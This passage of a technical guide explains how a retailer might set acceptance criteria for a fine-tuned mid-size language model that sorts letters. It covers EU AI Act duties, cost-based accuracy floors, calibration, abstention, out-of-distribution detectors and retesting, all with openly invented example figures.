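1 + (m − 1)ρ

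With 50 letters per clerk and a correlation of 0.05, the factor is 3.45, so 200 letters in each group carry about as much information as 58 independent letters. Accepting some learning is usually better when there are only eight clerks.

Surveying staff is no substitute for these measurements. Programmers in the experiment by Mozannar and colleagues rated CodeLlama-34B as less helpful than the 7-billion-parameter version, although they worked faster with the larger model. Souaid, Ryu and colleagues (2026), in *Clinician Use of a General-Purpose Large Language Model in Hospital Medicine*, relied on two surveys to judge a two-month pilot. Reported use barely changed, from 18 of 20 respondents to 15 of 17, but the response rate fell from 71.4% to 48.6%. Usage logs would have shown the true share of users, which would have been about 43% if everyone who didn't answer the second survey had stopped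 using the model.

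## Setting acceptance criteria for a mid-size model

The tests so far give the retailer scores, gaps, spreads and failure rates, but it still has to decide for itself which results are good enough. As of early December 2026, the EU's AI Act, the guidance from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the ISO/IEC 24029 series on neural networks contain no numerical threshold for language models. An organisation that builds a system from a downloaded model is usually responsible for that system.

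The retailer should therefore base its limits on what mistakes cost and how well its current process works. A model should pass only if its score clears the limit by more than the margin of error. The model's confidence can help decide which letters a person should check, but it is least reliable on unfamiliar material.

### What the AI Act requires

*Article 15* of the Act (European Commission) requires high-risk systems to have "an appropriate level" of accuracy and robustness, and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy and the metrics in the instructions for use. Systems must also be as resilient as possible to errors and faults, including those that arise from interaction with people, and a backup plan is one way to achieve this. The article sets no numerical thresholds, but it requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks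 and measurement methods.

These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III of the Act and to 2 August 2028 for products covered by Annex I, such as medical devices and lifts. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) points out that these dates will stand even if the technical standards are late. Annex III includes recruitment and credit checks but not sorting post, so Article 15 probably won't apply to the retailer's mailroom. It would apply if the retailer used the same model to sort job applications.

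Harmonised standards are meant to turn such general duties into procedures, but only one, EN 18286 on quality management, is in place. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reports that providers who follow it are presumed to comply with Article 17. That article covers how a company manages its work, so a provider could follow the standard and still have to choose every accuracy limit itself.

The standard on accuracy and robustness, prEN 18229-2, is still a draft, according to the German standards body DIN's project page, *AI trustworthiness framework*. Its scope may be changing, because the title mentions accuracy and robustness but the abstract describes transparency. DIN also lists a separate part on accuracy alone, which began in August 2026. The abstract in StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes that part as guidance for every sector, so it is unlikely to set a pass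 mark for language models.

Spain's AI supervisor has published guides to Article 15. According to Mondaq's *AESIA's Specialised Technical Guides*, they advise providers to choose metrics based on the system's purpose and risks, and to attach a measure of uncertainty to its outputs. These recommendations are sensible, but they don't specify how accurate a system has to be.

### NIST and ISO/IEC 24029

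NIST's voluntary AI Risk Management Framework (2023) recommends that organisations measure whether a system is valid, reliable and robust. By design, it does not prescribe how much risk they should tolerate.

The ISO/IEC 24029 series describes ways to assess the robustness of neural networks. Genorma's catalogue entry *prEN ISO/IEC 24029-2* describes the second part as a methodology for using formal methods. Formal methods aim to prove that a network's output can't change anywhere within a defined range of inputs. For instance, a proof might cover every version of an image in which no pixel differs from the original by more than 1%.

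Such proofs are hard to apply to language models. A letter with 1,500 characters has about 37,500 versions with one wrong character and about 700 million with two. Running the model on all of them isn't feasible, and proof tools have mostly worked on far smaller networks. The retailer has to test a sample instead, and can use it to estimate how often an answer changes but not to guarantee that it never will.

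### Who is responsible for a modified model

The EU AI Act has separate duties for models and for systems built from them. Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025) notes that the Act contains no rule on who is responsible for a general-purpose model after someone else fine-tunes it. The European Commission has filled the gap with guidelines. Its *General FAQ* explains that a company becomes the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute. Even then, the company only has to document its changes and new training data. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

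Hardly any fine-tuning comes near that limit. The law firm Freshfields explains that if a company can't find out or estimate the original compute, it should use a third of 10²³ operations as the limit for an ordinary general-purpose model. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token. If the retailer fine-tunes a 27-billion-parameter model on 20,000 letters of 1,000 tokens each and goes through them three times, the training takes about 10¹⁹ operations, less than a three-thousandth of the limit.

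The duties for high-risk systems don't depend on compute. According to datalawgy's *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a company can take on a provider's obligations by putting its name on a high-risk system, by modifying it substantially, or by giving another system a high-risk purpose. A retailer that turned a downloaded model into a recruitment tool would therefore probably have to comply with Article 15 itself, even if it had done little or no training of its own.

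A company building on a mid-size model might also get little help from its developer. The Commission explains that developers of free and open-source models may be exempt from giving documentation to companies that build on those models, unless the model poses systemic risk. They still have to publish a summary of the training content, which may help with the contamination checks.

### The criteria

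The table sets out seven criteria for the retailer. The limits in the last column are invented, and another organisation would need different ones.

| Criterion | Measure | Reason | Example limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor for the worst domain | Accuracy on the worst kind of letter, at the lower end of its 95% interval | An average can hide a kind of letter on which the model fails | At least 80% |
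| Loss from the in-domain score | Accuracy on emails minus accuracy on letters | After a large loss, results on emails are a poor guide to letters | Investigate above 10 points |
| Perturbation spread | Best minus worst score across equivalent versions, less the spread from repeated runs | Senders choose their own wording | At most 3 points |
| Retained ability | Loss on emails and summaries after fine-tuning, at the upper end of its interval | The same model still does those jobs | At most 3 points |
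| Retained safety | Rate of harmful answers, at its 95% upper limit, compared with the original model | Narrow training can change behaviour on other subjects | At most 0.5%, with no significant rise |
| Calibrated confidence | Average gap between confidence and accuracy | Clerks need to know which answers to check | At most 3 points |
| Form that will run | Every test above, on the quantised copy with the real prompt and length limit | Scores from a 16-bit copy may not apply | No exceptions |

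A large drop from the in-domain score is a reason to investigate the model, not to reject it. In the natural language inference experiments, the gap widened during fine-tuning while accuracy in the new domains rose, so a strict limit on the gap could favour a model that is less accurate both in-domain and in new domains. The retailer's model got 92% of emails and 84% of letters right, a drop of 8 points. With 400 of each, the true drop could plausibly be as high as 12.5 points. The retailer should check whether the letters are simply harder before counting the drop against the model.

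The number of test emails needed depends on how much loss of ability the retailer will accept. If 6% of emails get a different result after fine-tuning but the model is no worse overall, the retailer needs about 520 emails for an 80% chance of showing that the loss is below 3 percentage points. For safety, ruling out a failure rate of 0.5% or more takes about 600 answers with no failures.

### Setting the floor from costs

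A floor of 80% needs a justification. One way to find it is to ask at what accuracy the model would do no better than the present arrangement. Let a be the accuracy of the clerks who now sort the letters, r their cost per letter, m the model's running cost per letter and C the average cost of a mistake. The model breaks even at an accuracy of

a − (r − m)/C

In the invented pilot, clerks without the model got 83% of letters right. Suppose a clerk costs £1.60 per letter, the model costs 10p and an average mistake costs £50. The model then saves £150 per 100 letters, which covers three more mistakes, so the accuracy floor is 80%. If a mistake cost £10, the floor would be 68%, and at £500 it would be just under 83%.

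The right accuracy floor depends on the alternative as much as on the cost. If letters now wait a week to be read, many deadlines pass in the meantime, and even a model with 75% accuracy could be an improvement. If another model already gets 88% right for the same price, a floor of 80% is too low.

An average cost can conceal important differences between mistakes. Suppose a missed deadline costs £455 and a needless urgent flag costs £5. If one mistake in ten is a missed deadline, the average is £50. A second model with the same accuracy, but with two missed deadlines in every ten mistakes, has an average of £95. The retailer should therefore set a separate floor for urgent letters. It should also flag a letter whenever the chance that it is urgent exceeds

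5/(5 + 455)

or about 1%, because 90 needless flags cost less than one missed deadline.

### An invented example of passing and failing

Suppose a model does worst on letters from regulators, getting 84% of them right, and the minimum acceptable score is 80%. The table gives the lower end of the 95% confidence interval, which is 1.96 standard errors below the model's score.

| Letters tested | Letters right | Score | Lower 95% bound | Result |
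|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 336 | 84% | 80.4% | Pass |
| 200 | 168 | 84% | 78.9% | Fail |

The model is the same in both rows. With 200 letters, the retailer hasn't shown whether the true accuracy is above or below 80%. The obvious response is to test more letters.

The retailer should plan for that before it starts. If it keeps adding letters and stops as soon as the model passes, a poor model gets several chances to pass by luck. If it plans two looks at the data, the second after twice as many letters, it can allow for this by using 2.18 standard errors at each look instead of 1.96. The result after 400 letters would then have a lower bound of 80.01%, which only just passes.

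A strict rule can also reject good models. A model with a true accuracy of 84% has only about a 58% chance of passing a test of 400 letters. Raising that chance to 80% takes about 660 letters. If the retailer tests four kinds of letter, with 400 of each, a model with a true accuracy of 84% on every kind has only about an 11% chance of passing all four tests. A retailer that can't afford more labels could start using the model on the kinds of letter where it passes, and collect labelled letters of the other kinds from daily work.

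### The case against fixed thresholds

With a threshold of 80%, a model that scores 80.1% passes and one that scores 79.9% fails, although the two would make practically the same number of mistakes. Scores also depend on the test set. A model that scores 78% on difficult letters picked by the legal department may be better than one that scores 88% on easy letters. And once a team's project depends on meeting the threshold, the team has a reason to adjust prompts or drop awkward test items until the model passes.

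Costs also change, so a floor based on last year's clerks and models may be wrong by the time anyone applies it. These are good reasons for the open wording of Article 15, which has to cover both loan decisions and lifts.

But without a fixed limit, people who have already spent months on a model may decide afterwards that its score was good enough. The best compromise is to fix the method for setting the limit in advance and let the limit itself change. The retailer can write down how it will calculate the limit, which letters it will use and who will decide in a close case. It can then run the model and the present arrangement on the same letters and compare their total costs, so that the difficulty of the letters doesn't skew the comparison. Fixed limits are best kept for harms that no saving could justify, such as dangerous advice to a customer.

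### Calibrated confidence

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy, so that answers given with 80% confidence are right 80% of the time. For a one-word label, the confidence can be the probability the model assigns to that word. This works less well after a long chain of thought, because the reasoning has usually settled the answer and the probability is close to 100%. Running the model ten times and counting how often it gives the same label is often more informative.

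The table divides the same invented 400 letters by confidence.

| Confidence | Letters | Average confidence | Letters right | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 240 | 98% | 228 | 95% |
| Medium | 100 | 85% | 72 | 72% |
| Low | 60 | 60% | 36 | 60% |

Expected calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by the size of each group:

Σ (letters in group / all letters) × |accuracy − confidence|

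Here the measure is 0.6 × 3 + 0.25 × 13 + 0.15 × 0, or about 5 points, which exceeds the example limit of 3. The measure is noisy for small groups. For instance, the low group's accuracy is uncertain by 12 points either way.

Calibration alone isn't enough. A model that gave every letter a confidence of 84% would have no calibration error, but nobody could use its confidence to decide which letters to check. AUROC measures how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. It is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counted as half, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. For the letters in the table it is 0.76.

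The Brier score combines the two qualities. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the confidence and y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. The model in the table scores about 0.120, while a constant confidence of 84% would score 0.134.

The usual repair for overconfidence is temperature scaling. With two labels, it replaces a confidence p by the value p′ for which

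ln(p′/(1 − p′)) = ln(p/(1 − p))/T

and the tester chooses T to fit a set of labelled examples. With T = 1.5, a confidence of 98% becomes 93% and one of 85% becomes 76%. This brings the calibration error down to about 2.7 points, although the retailer should confirm that on letters it didn't use to choose T. The order of the answers stays the same, so AUROC doesn't improve.

The temperature T has to be fitted to the kind of text the model will handle in use. Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, cite earlier findings that neural models are well calibrated only on in-domain inputs, even after temperature scaling. A T fitted to emails may therefore leave the model overconfident about letters. The safest remedy is to refit T on a few hundred labelled letters of the new kind.

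### Letting the model abstain

Abstention means that the model passes a case to a person instead of answering. Testers score it with a risk–coverage curve, which plots the error rate on the cases the model keeps (the risk) against the share it keeps (the coverage). In the invented example, the error rate is 16% if the model keeps every letter, 12% if it passes the low group to a person, and 5% if it keeps only the high group, which is 60% of the letters.

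The cost calculation also shows that a letter should go to a clerk when the model's chance of being right is below about 80%, the same figure as the floor. Poor calibration can put letters on the wrong side of this cut-off. The medium group has a confidence of 85%, so the model keeps those letters, but it gets only 72% of them right. If clerks would get 83% right, keeping them costs the retailer an extra £3.90 per letter. After temperature scaling, the group's confidence is 76%, so the letters go to the clerks.

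Letters that are hard for the model may also be hard for clerks. If clerks get 83% of the medium and low groups right, the combined accuracy is 90%. If they get only 75% right, it is 87%, and passing the medium group to clerks no longer saves money. The retailer can measure clerks' accuracy on these letters by including some of those on which the model is least confident in the pilot.

Huang and colleagues looked for a signal of correctness that would be more reliable in new domains. One of their five tasks asks whether an item costs between two given prices. In the out-of-domain version, a lira sign replaces the dollar sign, which should make no difference but lowers accuracy. Their best method was counterfactual simulation.

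1. Find the part of the model's activations that carries the key intermediate result, such as whether the price is above the lower limit.
2. Run the model on the new question and copy that part of its activations.
3. Insert the copy while the model processes other questions that it is known to answer correctly.
4. If the model keeps giving the answer it gave to the new question, it probably used its normal method, and its answer is more likely to be right.

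In-domain, methods of this kind did about as well as ordinary confidence or slightly better. Under distribution shift, counterfactual simulation improved average AUROC by 13.84% over earlier methods. This method needs access to the weights, which a downloaded model provides. It also needs a known account of how the model solves the task, which Huang and colleagues took from published work. The result is promising, but the retailer can't use the method yet because nobody has such an account for judging whether a solicitor's letter is urgent.

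### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

A detector of unfamiliar inputs compares new texts with a reference set and flags the ones that look different. It doesn't predict whether an answer is right. Testers usually report AUROC and the false positive rate at 95% detection, which is the share of ordinary texts that the detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 95% of the unusual ones.

In *Trust The Typical*, Ganguly, Sankar and colleagues (2026) built a detector called T3 from about 40,000 harmless prompts. Three small embedding models turn each text into vectors, and the detector measures how closely the text's neighbourhood matches that of the reference texts. A statistical model fitted only to harmless prompts then scores how unusual each text is. On OffensEval and Davidson, two sets of offensive posts, T3's false positive rates were 2.0% and 3.5%, compared with 75.2% and 61.7% for the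 best rival. Running T3 alongside a language model added less than 6% to the computing time.

Ganguly and colleagues present T3 as a way to detect harm, but the design of their test makes that doubtful. The harmful texts came from the two benchmarks, which consist of tweets, and the harmless ones came from the researchers' own collection of instructions, so a detector that only separated tweets from instructions would also do very well. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that look harmful, T3 did produce 75% fewer false alarms than traditional methods, so it probably detects more than where a text came from. The distinction between harm and source matters less to the retailer, which wants to know about any unfamiliar letter, harmful or not.

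Even when a detector's false positive rate is low, most of its alarms can be false. If 10 of 1,000 letters are unfamiliar, a detector with a 2% false positive rate catches 9 or 10 of them and also flags about 20 ordinary ones. At a rate of 61.7%, it would flag over 600 ordinary letters, and the clerks would soon ignore it.

Suresh and colleagues looked inside the language model instead. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that describes the model's activations x as a short list of active features and then rebuilds them as x̂. Their score for an input is

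|x − x̂|²/s + Σ zᵢ ln((1 − pᵢ)/pᵢ)

where s is the typical rebuilding error, zᵢ is how active feature i is and pᵢ is how often it is active in training examples. A feature that is active in 1% of examples adds 4.6 per unit of activity, and one that is active in half of them adds nothing. The score is therefore high when the activations are hard to describe or involve rare features.

In the small model trained on clean stories, a typo in every word increased the number of active features by nearly 30% on average. The number also rose in Llama 3.1 8B as typos lowered its exam score. Counting these features requires a sparse autoencoder for the exact model. One already existed for Llama 3.1 8B, but for many mid-size models someone would have to train one.

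Detection alone doesn't prevent mistakes. When Suresh and colleagues put typos into 5% of the words, the accuracy of GPT-5-thinking-nano fell from 91.3% to 86.5%, although most of its written reasoning suggests it had noticed them. Detectors of this kind also miss concept shift, since the letters can look the same as before, and they may flag a letter with an unusual layout that is easy to sort.

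Fine-tuning can also make a model worse at detecting out-of-domain text. Ganguly and colleagues cite research in which pretrained models were often better detectors than fine-tuned ones, because training on a task breaks up the groups that similar texts form in the activations. The retailer should therefore use a separate embedding model for detection. It can test the detector by leaving one kind of letter out of the reference set and checking how many letters of that kind it flags. It should also check that the fine-tuned model makes more mistakes on flagged letters than on the rest, since otherwise the flags only create work.

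### Choosing a smaller model, a larger one or a narrower use

If the model fails, the retailer can try a larger one or restrict what the model does. If it passes comfortably, a smaller one may be enough. The retailer can compare these options using the same cost calculation. The figures below are invented and are again based on an assumed cost of £50 per mistake.

| Option | Accuracy | Running cost per letter | Cost of mistakes per letter | Total |
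|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clerks alone | 83% | £1.60 | £8.50 | £10.10 |
| Smaller model | 78% | £0.03 | £11.00 | £11.03 |
| Mid-size model | 84% | £0.10 | £8.00 | £8.10 |
| Mid-size model, clerks take the 40% it is least sure of | 87% | £0.74 | £6.50 | £7.24 |
| Larger hosted model | 87% | £0.40 | £6.50 | £6.90 |

The smaller model has the highest total cost despite being the cheapest to run, because its additional mistakes cost far more than it saves in running costs. It would have the lowest total cost for a task in which a mistake costs a few pence, such as tagging newsletters.

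The larger model has the lowest total, but only by 34p. Using a hosted model also means sending the letters outside the company. An accuracy measured on 400 letters is uncertain by 3 or 4 points, which is worth up to £2 per letter here. The retailer can't be sure of the order of the last three rows until it has run the candidates on the same letters and compared them in pairs. The larger model also needs its own tests for spread and safety, since size alone was a poor guide to robustness in the experiments on rewording.

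Restricting the model's use is often the quickest solution. The retailer could leave regulators' letters to clerks and let the model handle suppliers' and landlords' letters, if it meets the acceptance criteria for those. It could also use the model only to set the order in which clerks read the post. A mistake would then delay a letter by a few hours instead of causing it to be missed, which lowers C and therefore the floor.

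### When to test again

An acceptance test applies to one model, one set of running conditions and one kind of material. A change in any of these requires a new test, but rarely requires repeating the full set of tests.

| Change | What to do |
|---|---|
| New weights, more fine-tuning or different quantisation | Repeat every test, including safety |
| New prompt, serving software or length limit | Repeat the tests of accuracy, spread and confidence |
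| New kind of sender, language or format | Test the worst domain again with the new material included |
| New rule about what counts as urgent | Relabel a sample and measure accuracy |
| More or fewer urgent letters than usual | Re-estimate how common they are and adjust the cut-off |
| More letters flagged as unfamiliar | Read the flagged letters and label a random sample |
| Costlier mistakes or a better alternative | Recalculate the limits |

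The retailer can detect some of these changes only by counting. If the detector normally flags 5% of 1,000 letters a week, chance alone will rarely take the number above 70, so a week with 90 flags is worth investigating. To catch concept shift, the retailer also needs a regular random sample of letters labelled by a lawyer. Labelling 50 a week gives 400 in eight weeks, although only some will be of the worst kind. The retailer should also replace part of the test set each time, because a team that keeps adjusting its prompts to the same letters will eventually overfit to them.

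High-risk systems already in use when the EU's new rules start to apply generally fall under them only if their design changes significantly after that date, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 whether they change or not. In June 2026, CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* reported that the EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification. Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline* lists guidance on monitoring systems in use as due by 2 September 2027. Until both appear, it will be hard to know whether a new round of fine-tuning counts as a significant change. An organisation with a high-risk system should therefore keep the weights, settings, test items and results of every version it has run.
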